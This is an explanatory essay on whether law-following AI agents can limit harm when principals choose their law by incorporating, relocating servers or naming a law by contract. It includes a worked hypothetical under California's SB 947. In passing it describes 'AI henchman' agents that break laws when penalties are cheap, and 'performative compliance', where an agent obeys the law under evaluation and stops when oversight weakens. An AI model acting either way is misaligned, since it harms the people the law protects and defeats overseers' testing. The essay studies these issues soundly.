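# Jurisdiction shopping and regulatory competition as limits on law-following AI

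## Law-following AI and the freedom to choose one's law

Law-following AI is a proposal to design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their principal, the person or organisation they work for, wants them to. AI agents are systems that carry out computer tasks on someone's behalf. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, sets out the idea at length. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own law, such as a country or a US state, and the word also covers that territory's authority to make, judge or enforce law. Jurisdiction shopping, a much older idea than law-following AI, means arranging one's affairs so that a more permissive law applies. Companies do this when they incorporate in Delaware, and shipowners when they register a vessel in Panama. Regulatory competition occurs when lawmakers change their rules to attract or keep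 mobile firms.

An AI that obeys the law obeys a particular state's law, and its principal can often influence which state that is. Law-following AI might help preserve collective human control, meaning people's ability to use laws, elections, courts and work to steer the institutions that govern their lives. It is much less clear whether it can still do so when the principal chooses the law.

### What the proposal asks of an AI agent

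O'Keefe and colleagues consider a loyal AI agent that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as an expert would, and compare two ways of building it. An "AI henchman" weighs legal penalties against gains. It avoids crimes that would lose its principal more than they bring in and commits the others, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. A law-following AI serves its principal as well as it can within the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define it as refusing both illegal orders and illegal means to a lawful end, so an agent told only to win a contract may not bribe the purchasing officer.

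The distinction comes from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an "internal point of view", the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a guide to conduct. Nobody can make everyone take Hart's attitude, but developers can choose how their agents behave, and O'Keefe and colleagues want them to build agents that act as if they held it.

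Most technical work on alignment aims at intent alignment rather than law-following. An intent-aligned AI reliably tries to do what its principal intends. O'Keefe and colleagues regard intent alignment as necessary and still unsolved. They also point out that achieving it would not solve the henchman problem, since an intent-aligned agent could still faithfully carry out a criminal's intentions. They propose keeping the agent loyal to its principal, but only within the limits of the law. They do not ask for obedience to every rule. They care far more about the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law than about jaywalking, and they would let an agent take some legal risk where the law is unclear.

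Developers could write their own ethical limits into an agent instead of having it follow the law. They already do some of this, under the name of value alignment, and O'Keefe and colleagues think it has a legitimacy problem. Their example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and prompted complaints that a few companies were building their employees' politics into everyone's tools. Law has a stronger claim to legitimacy because elected legislatures pass it and independent courts check it. People also largely agree on where to find it, it is usually clearer than an ethical maxim, and there is a procedure for settling disputes about what it means. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that its moral authority is imperfect, and they do not want it to be the only constraint on an AI.

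Much of the case for law-following AI is about a republic governing its own members. Suppose a principal picks a distant state's statute because it is mild. The statute may be clear, and that state's courts may settle disputes about it well, so the procedural advantages remain. But the people affected by the agent's work had no vote on the statute, so the democratic part of the case for following it no longer applies.

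O'Keefe and colleagues argue most strongly for law-following in AI that governments use. A human prison warden who unlawfully withholds a prisoner's medicine can face a civil rights suit, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent did the same in a US state with strong immunity from suit, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the statute creates liability only for a "person". A larger danger is that AI agents could help an elected leader become a dictator. Such a leader needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse, but AI agents willing to follow illegal orders would not. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the state to test agents for law-following before deploying them in sensitive posts. They are unsure what advance requirements, if any, are justified for private users.

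Government is also where the choice of law matters least. A prison service cannot reincorporate abroad, and most officials are bound by their own constitution. Governments have sometimes tried to avoid their own courts. The United States held prisoners at Guantánamo Bay partly because its lawyers thought federal courts could not hear the prisoners' cases there. The Supreme Court ruled otherwise in 2004. Private principals can change jurisdiction far more easily, and the proposal for law-following AI is least settled for them.

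### The slow loss of control

Law-following AI has to address the worry, raised by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because none of these systems can run without human work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms have to care what workers and shoppers want. If AI replaces the workers, these systems no longer depend on human work, and people's votes and purchases lose influence too. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and firms that have grown rich on automation can spend the money on shaping policy and opinion. Those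 who resist the pressure to take humans out of the loop lose ground to those who do not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions would not be sufficient. It seems to follow, though this is an inference from their argument, that no single step need be illegal, since laying off staff, lobbying and buying software are ordinary lawful acts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and argues that all accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress.

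O'Keefe and colleagues do not offer their proposal as a remedy for this. They mention inequality and the displacement of workers as serious risks but set them aside to focus on life, liberty and the rule of law. Their proposal might still help. Voters who dislike where automation is going can pass laws about it, such as a tax on automated profits or a rule that a human must make certain decisions. Henchmen would obey such laws only about as far as they were enforced. Law-following agents would comply from the day the laws took effect, even in the many cases no inspector would check, but only for as long as the laws applied to them.

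### Breaking a law, evading it and leaving it

In a hypothetical case, State A passes a law that only a human may reject a loan application. A lender there tells its law-following AI agent to reject applications itself, and the agent refuses. The lender then asks the agent to plan how to do the same business from State B, which has no such law.

If the agent had obeyed the first order, the lender would have broken A's law by doing what it forbids while still subject to it. The second order could lead to either of two results. The lender might register a subsidiary in B with a letterbox and no staff, book its loans there and carry on from the same office. That is evasion, because only the paperwork has changed. Whether it is also illegal depends on A's anti-avoidance rules, which let a court disregard an arrangement made mainly to escape a law. Or the lender might close its business in A,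 hire people in B and lend to B's residents. It would then be outside the law's reach, and A would have no more claim to regulate its loans than those of any other foreign bank.

A law-following AI refuses the first of these by design. How it treats the letterbox depends on A's law and how the agent interprets it. It has no grounds to refuse a real move, and it would be odd to want it to, since people also leave countries to escape bad laws. Real cases will often fall in between. For example, a lender might move to a proper office in B but still lend over the internet to people in A.

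O'Keefe and colleagues mention borders as a help to criminals, whose AI henchmen could work remotely across jurisdictions and hide their identities. A principal who relocates lawfully has no need to hide. Relocation also opens a second gap, in the mandate itself. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties on those who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents, so that the agents are law-following. But those duties would themselves be the law of a particular state. A principal who moves to a state without them gets a milder law for an obedient agent to follow, and perhaps also the freedom to run an AI henchman.

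### What ties an act to a state

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers. The power to make law lets a state set rules for people and their conduct. The power to judge lets its courts hear a case and bind the parties to the result. The power to enforce lets it carry out that result by arresting someone, seizing money or shutting down a server.

These powers do not reach equally far. State A may make a law about loans that a firm in B offers to A's residents, and A's courts may hear a borrower's complaint, but A's police may not search the firm's office in B unless B agrees. For a firm run by Holmes's bad man, a law that A cannot enforce in B is close to no law at all. A law-following AI, by contrast, should comply if A's law applies to the loan, whether or not A could seize the server. The design could therefore, in principle, extend a state's law to places where its police cannot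 act, but only as far as the state's power to make law extends.

A state usually claims authority to regulate an act because of a connecting factor, a fact that ties the act to that state, such as where the company is, where the server is or where the affected person lives. A principal can change some of these facts much more easily than others. A company can change its place of registration with some filings, and may be able to move to a server in another state with a few clicks in a cloud provider's settings, but a lender cannot change where its borrowers live. A principal's freedom to choose its law therefore depends heavily on which connecting factor the law uses, and states do not all use the same ones.

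### The principal's four moves

A principal who wants a different law has four main ways to get one.

1. **Incorporate elsewhere.** The principal forms its company under another state's law, or converts an existing one. Under the internal affairs rule, which US states and many others apply, relations among the owners, directors and officers then follow the law of the place of incorporation, even if every employee stays put. What the company owes its customers, workers and neighbours mostly does not change.
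2. **Move operations.** The principal relocates the staff, offices or data centres. This costs the most and changes the most connecting factors. AI may make it cheaper, since, as Kulveit and colleagues note, firms can deploy AI systems worldwide without the geographical limits that apply to human staff.
3. **Route single tasks abroad.** The business stays at home and sends out only the step that the home law forbids, for example the scoring of a loan application, to a server or contractor in a state that allows it.
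4. **Choose a law by contract.** The parties write into their agreement which state's law governs it. This costs a line of text, but it binds only those who agreed to it, and states commonly refuse to let such a clause displace their criminal law or their basic consumer protections.

An AI agent makes all of these easier to plan, using skills it also needs to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect their agents to find the applicable laws, reason about them and keep track of changes. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues shows quick progress, with GPT-5 scoring almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal reasoning. An agent that can work out that A's law forbids a step can usually also work out which fact would have to change for that law to stop applying.

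The 2025 article ends with a research agenda of ten questions, none of them about which country's law an AI should follow. In the second, O'Keefe and colleagues ask which laws an AI should have to follow, and they rank laws by importance within one legal system, from murder and the Constitution down to jaywalking. In a footnote, they assume that everything relevant in their two invented stories of AI crime happens within US jurisdiction. That is a reasonable simplification in an article mostly about American government, and they acknowledge that they leave a good deal unanswered.

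*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a broader paper on using law to align AI, discusses which country's or region's law an AI should follow in a given context. Under its approach, the AI determines the applicable jurisdiction for each decision and then applies its rules, perhaps with the help of regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law. This kind of lookup takes the current facts as given. If the connecting factor is the place where the lender decides, and the lender moved its decisions to B last week, the lookup will correctly return B's law.

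## Which country's law an AI would follow

Before an AI can look up the applicable law, somebody has to tell it which fact determines that law, such as the location of the server, the developer's offices or the user. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists the main options without choosing among them. The options differ considerably in how easily a principal can get the law it wants.

### Five possible rules

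The AI could follow the law of the place where its servers run. A principal can change that location in a few clicks. Cloud providers also shift work between data centres to spread the load, so the governing law could change from one request to the next without anyone intending it. Almost the only advantage of this rule is that the state whose law applies is also the one whose police can switch the server off.

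If an AI followed the law of the place where its developer is based, a principal would find it far harder to change which law applied. A firm cannot move OpenAI out of San Francisco. It can switch to a model from another country, but only a few companies build the most capable ones. The drawback is that users elsewhere would have AIs that followed laws their own voters had no part in making. A bakery in Lyon that used an American model, for example, would have an assistant that followed Californian employment law.

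Firms could also avoid unwelcome rules if an AI followed the law of the deploying company or its users, although this may seem a more natural choice because they give the orders. A company can have its registration in one state, its head office in another and branches in forty more, and only the registration is easy to move. The user's law would depend on where the person typing is, so a firm that dislikes the answer its manager gets in Berlin can ask a colleague in Dubai to type the same request.

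Another option is for the AI to follow the law of the people its act affects. A principal could then escape a strict state's law only by giving up its customers or staff there, which is expensive and means the act no longer affects that state's residents. This rule also best fits the democratic case for law-following. But an agent may not know whom it will affect, and one piece of faulty software can do damage in a hundred countries with different laws. An agent whose acts affect residents of a repressive state would also have to follow that state's law.

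Finally, the AI could follow whatever law a contract names. *Legal Alignment* suggests that an AI could determine the jurisdiction from sources such as legal agreements, geolocation data, and information about the user or deployer. It also suggests putting jurisdictional rules in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The business deploying the AI often writes that prompt, so if the model accepts whatever jurisdiction it finds there, a firm could choose Nevada law by naming Nevada in the prompt.

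*Legal Alignment* also leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should set the choice-of-law rule. Users could pick a law that allows almost anything they want the AI to do. If developers set the rule, a few companies would decide which law applies around the world, which resembles the legitimacy problem that O'Keefe and colleagues see in value alignment. Courts have experience with these questions, but they rule after the event, and an agent needs an answer before it acts. Legislators have the best claim to set the rule, though each legislature has limited jurisdiction and will probably favour a rule that extends its own reach.

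### How courts choose

Courts have long handled disputes that touch several states by deciding first whether they may hear the case, and then which state's law applies. The court and the law it applies often belong to different states. For example, a court in Madrid can hear a claim against a Spanish company and decide it under Polish law. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that an AI must also be able to separate these two questions.

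In the EU, the Rome II regulation of 2007 determines which country's law applies to most claims for harm that don't arise from a contract. Under the general rule in Article 4, the court applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the event that caused it took place or where its indirect consequences are felt. If a German firm's AI agent, running on a server in Iceland, wipes a hospital's records in Poland, Polish law governs the hospital's claim.

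Article 4 has two exceptions. If the party who did the harm and the party who suffered it both habitually live in the same country, the court applies that country's law. If the case as a whole has a manifestly closer connection with another country, perhaps because the parties already had a contract there, the court applies that country's law instead. A company's habitual residence is the place of its central administration, so a letterbox registration elsewhere does not change it. These rules leave a principal little room to choose which law applies. However, Rome II excludes privacy violations and defamation, which an AI can easily commit, and each member state applies its own choice-of-law rules to those.

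American courts weigh more facts. About half the states use a test from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a 1971 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The court looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the event and the parties. It considers where the injury occurred, where the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties live, do business or are incorporated, and where any relationship between them was centred. It weighs each fact by its importance to the issue in dispute and considers the policies behind the competing laws. A principal can choose where to incorporate, and it might also be able to choose the place of conduct if a court accepted that an AI acts where its server is. Neither is likely to outweigh an injury and a working relationship that are both in one other state.

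The choice of court can change which law applies, because each court uses its own test to decide. Nevada's courts use the most significant relationship test for torts, which are wrongful harms. California's courts compare the interests of the states involved and apply the law of the state whose policy would suffer more if ignored. An AI agent told to follow "the applicable law" has to act before anyone has sued, so it would have to guess which court would hear the case.

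### Twenty dismissals in California

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which regulates the use of software to discipline and dismiss staff (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system for these decisions. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the output, for example against personnel files, peer reviews or a manager's evaluation. The employer must discard any output the human cannot corroborate. The employee receives a written notice and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

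The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers employees but not independent contractors. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader bill, which failed in 2025, would have covered contractors too. Some federal defence and aviation work is exempt. A union can also waive the law in a collective agreement that protects its members from algorithmic management in other ways.

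In a hypothetical case, a firm incorporated in Nevada has all its warehouse staff near Sacramento, California. In August 2027 its personnel manager, who also works there, tells an AI agent to pick the twenty least productive workers and dismiss them that night, without anyone checking the list. The agent uses a model from a San Francisco developer and runs on servers in a Gulf state. The employment contracts name Nevada law. This example assumes that neither Nevada nor the Gulf state limits dismissal by AI. The assumption is realistic for Nevada, since the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), described his bill as the first such law in the nation.

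| Rule the AI follows | Law in this case | Response to the order | How the firm could get a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Gulf state | Complies | Already has the answer it wants |
| Developer | California | Refuses | Use a model from elsewhere |
| Company, by incorporation | Nevada | Complies | Already has the answer it wants |
| User | California | Refuses | Have a manager in Nevada type the order |
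| People affected | California | Refuses | Employ people in another state |
| Contract | Nevada | Complies | Already has the answer it wants |

The three rules under which the agent complies with the firm's request depend on the three facts that are easiest to arrange. The firm need not have arranged them for this purpose. Many companies incorporate in Nevada for reasons unrelated to AI, and a cloud contract may have put the servers in the Gulf because they were cheap. Under the developer rule the agent refuses, but only because the developer happens to be in California. The same rule would also make the agent refuse to dismiss workers in Texas because of a California law, even though Texas never passed such a law.

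Even if the agent refuses to break the law, it can still rank the workers and give the list to the manager, who can have someone check it against the personnel files and send the notices. That may take the firm a few extra days. Breaking the law would cost it $10,000 in civil penalties for the twenty dismissals, before any damages or lawyers' fees, and an AI henchman might well advise paying the penalties. With a penalty that small, compliance depends heavily on whether the agent treats the law as binding.

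SB 947 does not specify its geographic reach. It defines an employer as anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, "directly or indirectly, or through an agent or any other person", and the definition does not mention incorporation or servers. California courts presume that a statute applies only within the state unless legislators meant otherwise. In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), the California Supreme Court applied the state's law on pay statements according to whether flight crews had their main place of work in California, although the airline had its headquarters in Chicago. If courts read SB 947 the same way, it protects the Sacramento staff. A colleague who worked remotely from Reno, Nevada, would probably have no protection, and an agent that followed the law correctly would treat that colleague differently from the Sacramento staff.

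The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947, presumably in California. A California court hearing their case would only have to decide whether the statute covers the facts, without weighing California's law against Nevada's as it might in a private dispute. Rome II and the American test pick one law for a dispute between private parties, but several states' regulatory statutes can cover the same act at once. This is a problem for any lookup that returns a single jurisdiction.

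A dismissed worker might instead sue for wrongful dismissal in Nevada, where the court could hear the case because the firm is incorporated there. Under the most significant relationship test, though, the court would probably apply Californian law, since the worker did the job and lost it in California. Incorporating in Nevada would have given the firm's opponents one more court to sue in. The contract clause would not help the firm much either. Under California's Labor Code, workers who live and work in the state can generally void a clause their employer imposed if it deprives them of the protection of Californian law, unless their own lawyer negotiated it.

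SB 947 also exposes a gap in one common description of law-following. *Legal Alignment* suggests designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to them if they were human. But SB 947 does not stop a human supervisor from dismissing a warehouse worker without a second opinion, so an agent that reasoned as if it were the supervisor would find nothing wrong with the order. The agent has to recognize that the employer may not hand this decision over to software. O'Keefe and colleagues' definition, under which the agent refuses illegal orders, covers the case better. This matters because laws that reserve decisions for humans are among the main tools voters have for keeping people in charge.

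### What the agent would have to find out

The agent can get this case right only if it knows where the staff work, that nobody will check the list, and that SB 947 is in force. An instruction to dismiss the twenty lowest scorers includes none of these facts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation. An agent inside a company may see more, since it probably has the payroll records and needs an address for each dismissal letter. It usually can't tell where its own servers are unless somebody tells it.

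Some of the facts also call for judgement. Linna and Linna expect AI to have trouble with connecting factors such as a person's habitual residence or the place where damage occurred, which leave judges room to consider the circumstances. For example, a database would not clearly show the habitual residence of someone who works half the year in Sacramento and half in Reno. Developers could divide the job among several agents, one to find the competent court, another to find the applicable law and another to check the result, but Linna and Linna point out that each would still have to interpret the same ambiguous rules. Their paper discusses these difficulties but does not measure how often models fail.

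Courts also generally apply the version of the law that was in force when the events took place, and new laws often take effect in stages. The manager's order would breach SB 947 only if given on or after 1 July 2027. A model that finished training before September 2026 cannot have learned that Newsom signed the law, so it would have to look it up.

An agent that looks up the law can still be misled. According to the summary GovBuddy prints above the enacted text, employers need the worker's consent to use these systems for dismissals, and workers can sue for damages. The enacted text has no consent exception and gives enforcement to public officials. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which also covers earlier drafts, shows that lawmakers removed the workers' right to sue before the bill passed. An agent that read only the summary might collect twenty signed consent forms and go ahead with the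 dismissals.

A principal can also lie to its agent. The manager could write in the system prompt that the warehouse is in Texas, or use a virtual private network to make the request seem to come from abroad. The firm could remove the addresses from the records, or divide the work so that one agent ranks anonymous employee numbers and another sends letters that management has supposedly approved. The simplest lie is that a supervisor has already checked the list, which would let the firm evade the law whichever rule in the table the agent used.

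Human clerks fall for such lies too. An agent could at least check claims against records that are hard to falsify, such as payroll tax filings, and ask when something is missing. For a dismissal, asking is almost no trouble. A firm that lies also leaves logs and has broken the law it was trying to avoid. If the applicable law depended on the server's location or the contract, the firm would not have to lie.

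### Tests of whether models can tell

There is little evidence on how well models handle any of this. LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark on which newer models have improved quickly, includes exercises on whether an American court may hear a case. The model receives the relevant facts and applies a known legal test to them. The exercises do not cover which state's law the court would then use, or require the model to notice missing or false facts.

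*Legal Alignment* describes existing benchmarks of legal compliance as narrow, with several devoted to the EU's data protection regulation or its AI Act. A model can do well on these without having to work out whether EU law applies. The survey calls it "critical" to evaluate whether systems can determine jurisdiction accurately in practice, and also recommends testing whether they can identify the legally relevant facts.

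One useful test would keep the order the same and change a single fact. The agent should refuse when the staff work in Sacramento and comply when they work in Reno, and moving the server should make no difference. Another version could leave out the location and check whether the agent asks for it. The results would still need some caution, because an agent might behave differently when tested. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during evaluation and stops when oversight weakens, and she proposes a benchmark to detect it. She also criticises treating law as a stable stand-in for society's values, partly because AI operates across borders and legal regimes can conflict.

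### What developers tell their models

Developers already give their models some instructions about the law, and OpenAI publishes its own in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's March 2026 account, the Spec contains hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, including rules against behaviour that could "violate laws". The account does not specify whose laws. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi quotes the equivalent rule from the February 2025 version, "Comply with applicable laws", which leaves the model to work out which laws apply. A user cannot override a rule like this, but changing a connecting factor may change what it forbids. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec.

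Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Claude should act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws. It should not help a business take clearly illegal action against the business's own users, but this protection would not cover the twenty warehouse workers, who are not using Claude. The word "relevant", like "applicable", does not settle whose law counts. Anthropic also wants Claude to support checks on concentrated power even where no law requires them. A principal cannot escape such a commitment by reincorporating, although it comes from a company rather than a legislature.

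A commentary from the University of Oxford describes an omission from the constitution as regrettable, citing the global reach of systems like Claude, states' limited capacity or interest in regulating them, and the growing interest in international human rights standards for AI. Such standards would be harder to escape by moving to another country, but they would not have helped the warehouse workers much, because states decide for themselves on details such as whether a human must check a dismissal, and so far they have decided differently.

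## Why lawmakers compete, and whether they are doing so over AI

California requires a human to check a firing that software recommends, and Nevada does not. Voters in the two states may want different rules, but Nevada's lawmakers might also hope that lighter rules will attract employers, and California's might worry about losing some. Scholars have long disagreed about whether such competition serves the public. The answer depends largely on who can move, how much moving costs them, and who bears the harm afterwards.

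### Competition as a benefit

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, asked how a government could find out what its residents want to spend on things like police and parks. Asking them does not work, because a rational resident understates what he wants in the hope that others will pay for it. Tiebout saw no good solution for a national government. Towns are different because people can move between them. A family with children can pick a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer can pick one with a municipal course. If there are enough towns with different mixes of taxes and services, people sort themselves among them, and each town ends up spending roughly what its residents want.

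Tiebout based this on the assumptions that people move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. He also assumed that they live on dividends, so they needn't worry about finding a job. In his model, each town has an ideal size, which he illustrates with a beach that suits 13,000 people, and nothing one town does helps or harms the people in another.

Few of these assumptions hold when states compete over AI rules. Firms do most of the moving, so the moves show what firms want. The assumption that one state's rules don't harm its neighbours also fails. If a lender in State B uses unchecked software to reject applicants who live in State A, those applicants never chose B's rules and cannot escape them by moving house.

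### The race to the bottom, in numbers

The opposing theory is the race to the bottom, in which competition leaves every state with weaker rules than it would choose if firms could not move. In an invented example, States A and B each have an AI industry worth 10 a year to their residents in wages and taxes. Each also requires a human to review certain decisions, a protection its residents value at 3. If only one state drops the rule, half of the other state's industry moves there.

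| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | A gets 13, B gets 13 | A gets 8, B gets 15 |
| **A drops the rule** | A gets 15, B gets 8 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B keeps its rule, A does better by dropping its own (15 against 13). If B drops its rule, A still does better by dropping its own (10 against 8). B's lawmakers reason the same way, so both states drop the rule and end up with 10 each, although each would have had 13 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

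The result depends on how much industry moves. Suppose only 2 moved instead of 5. If one state dropped its rule, it would get 12, less than the 13 it had before. The other state would get 11, more than the 10 it would get by also dropping its rule. Both would then keep the rule. In this example, lawmakers face a dilemma only if the industry that would move is worth more to them than the rule.

Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, thought the argument was flawed, at least as a general case for national minimum standards. States sell firms the right to locate in their territory, and the price is the cost of complying with their taxes and rules. Revesz asked why this competition should be harmful when most people think competition among sellers of ordinary goods is healthy. He relied on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab in which capital moves freely,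 workers stay put, and states compete for capital by choosing both a tax rate and a pollution limit. Competition pushes the tax down until it just covers the public services that firms use. Each state then allows more pollution only while the extra wages are worth more to residents than the cleaner air they give up. In the model, the resulting limits are best for society.

Revesz also described when this breaks down. If a state taxes capital by more than its services cost, perhaps because it cannot raise the money another way, it will relax its pollution limits too far to attract more taxable capital. If it taxes capital too lightly, its limits will be too strict. The law professor Engel objected that the argument for efficient competition between states has little empirical basis.

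AI may push states towards the case in which rules are too lax. In the Oates and Schwab model, residents benefit from new capital because it raises their wages. If the new capital is AI that replaces workers, wages may not rise, and tax revenue becomes the main reason to attract it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that depend on taxes from AI profits. Such a state would collect far more than the cost of its services. This is an inference from combining the two works, since Revesz was writing about factories.

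Revesz distinguished a race to the bottom from harm that crosses a border. When B's lender rejects A's applicants, B gets the jobs and taxes while A's residents bear the harm. B's lawmakers could keep a lax rule for that reason alone, even if A never weakened its own. He also warned that a common standard on one subject may shift the competition to another. If two states had to adopt the same rule on automated dismissals, they could still compete for the same firms with weaker safety rules or lower taxes.

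### When a firm leaves

A firm will leave a strict state if C > M + L, where C is the yearly compliance cost it would save, M is the cost of moving, spread over the years, and L is the yearly profit it would lose in that state's market. L is profit before compliance costs, since those costs would otherwise be counted twice.

Suppose a lender earns $9 million a year from borrowers in State A, before paying $2 million a year for the human reviews that A requires. The lender's choice depends on the connecting factor in A's law.

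| Yearly figures, in millions of dollars | Rule covers software running on servers in A | Rule covers loans sold to people in A |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved (C) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cost of moving (M) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Profit lost in A (L) | 0 | 9.0 |
| Result | 2.0 > 0.1, so it leaves | 2.0 < 9.5, so it stays |

If the rule covers servers, the lender moves its software to B and keeps its customers in A. Even if it liked the rule, it would be under pressure to move, because competitors who moved could offer cheaper loans. If the rule covers sales, the lender can escape it only by closing its business in A, which costs far more than the reviews. Its competitors in A face the same rule wherever they run their software, so all the lenders can pass some of the cost on to borrowers. A small state has less power. If A's market were worth only $1 million a year to the lender, it would pull out.

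Law-following AI could lead to more jurisdiction shopping when a rule depends on an easily moved fact, a result its supporters may not want. A lender with an AI henchman can skip the reviews and expect to pay perhaps $50,000 a year in fines, so it has no reason to spend $100,000 on moving its servers. If the lender's agents refuse to break the law, it faces the $2 million cost of the reviews, and moving becomes attractive.

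Firms can also threaten to leave when they don't intend to go. Lawmakers cannot see a firm's compliance costs or its profits in each market, and firms have reason to overstate the costs and understate the profits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if the EU's regulations "bite". OpenAI still sells its products there.

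### What happened with taxes and pollution

The best-documented case of competition between states is corporate tax. The worldwide average corporate tax rate set by law fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, and *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) names competition between countries as one reason. The paper also estimates how much profit multinational companies book in tax havens, by comparing profits with wages. In Ireland, foreign-owned firms reported about $8 of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while local firms reported about 50 cents. In countries with higher taxes, foreign firms were slightly less profitable than local ones.

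Tørsløv and colleagues assumed that without profit shifting, foreign firms in a haven would earn about as much per dollar of wages as local firms, and treated the excess as shifted profit. They found that differences in the use of machinery could explain at most a tenth of the gap. They estimated that multinationals shifted $616 billion in 2015, or 36% of all the profits they made outside their home countries. A separate calculation based on royalties, interest and similar payments into havens gave about the same amount.

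*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, extended these estimates over nearly five decades. The share of foreign profits in havens rose from 4% in 1975 to 36% in 2015. In 2023 it was 34%, or $1,038 billion, and governments lost about 8% of their corporate tax revenue to profit shifting. The figures before 2015 are less certain because Gidron and colleagues had to assume that American firms always accounted for about half of the shifting.

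The small decline since 2015 came entirely from American firms. The United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% from 2018 and added measures against profit shifting. The share of foreign profits that American firms booked in havens then fell from more than half to 41% in 2023, while the share for firms based elsewhere rose from 27% to 31%. Gidron and colleagues think the anti-shifting measures had an effect, though they do not claim to have proved it. Some of the improvement may have come from the tax cut itself, in which case the United States kept more profits at home partly by taxing them less.

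Companies can do all this without moving their staff or customers. A parent company can sell a patent, a trademark or an algorithm to its Irish subsidiary and then pay the subsidiary to use it. In the condition for leaving, M is small and L is zero, much as for the lender that moved its server.

Polluting firms have to move factories, and the evidence for "pollution havens" (countries that attract dirty industry with weak rules) is weaker. Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, explain why early studies mostly found no effect. Those studies compared countries or industries at a single point in time, so they could not separate the effect of strict rules from other differences. For example, a country might have strict rules because it has a lot of heavy industry, which would hide the loss of any factories that the rules drove away. Later studies followed the same countries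 and industries over time and found small but statistically significant effects.

Other evidence also suggests that the effects are small:

- **A review of the research.** Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, found that strict rules could harm trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. The effects were small compared with general trends in production.
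- **Trade between countries.** The OECD's *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies* describes a study of manufacturing exports from 29 countries between 1990 and 2009. Stricter rules did not change a country's overall trade, but shifted it slightly from dirty industries to cleaner ones.
- **Manufacturing over twenty years.** Dechezlepretre (2020) attributed 1–3% of the change in manufacturing jobs, trade and investment to stricter environmental policy. France's carbon tax on industry cut emissions by 5% with no significant effect on jobs.
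- **Carbon trading.** The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the EU's system cut carbon emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, while its economic effects were either insignificant or positive.

These studies measure whether firms and trade move, not whether lawmakers weaken their rules for fear of losing firms, which can happen even if hardly any firm leaves. The tax evidence covers both questions, since profits moved and rates fell, though rates may have fallen for other reasons too.

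AI work is harder to move between jurisdictions than a patent but easier to move than a steel mill. A firm can send a loan application to a server abroad almost as easily as it can assign a patent. Moving a research laboratory is harder, and a firm with a warehouse in Sacramento would have to give it up to leave.

### A model of the contest over AI

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government decides whether to tolerate this or to step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can then leave the market.

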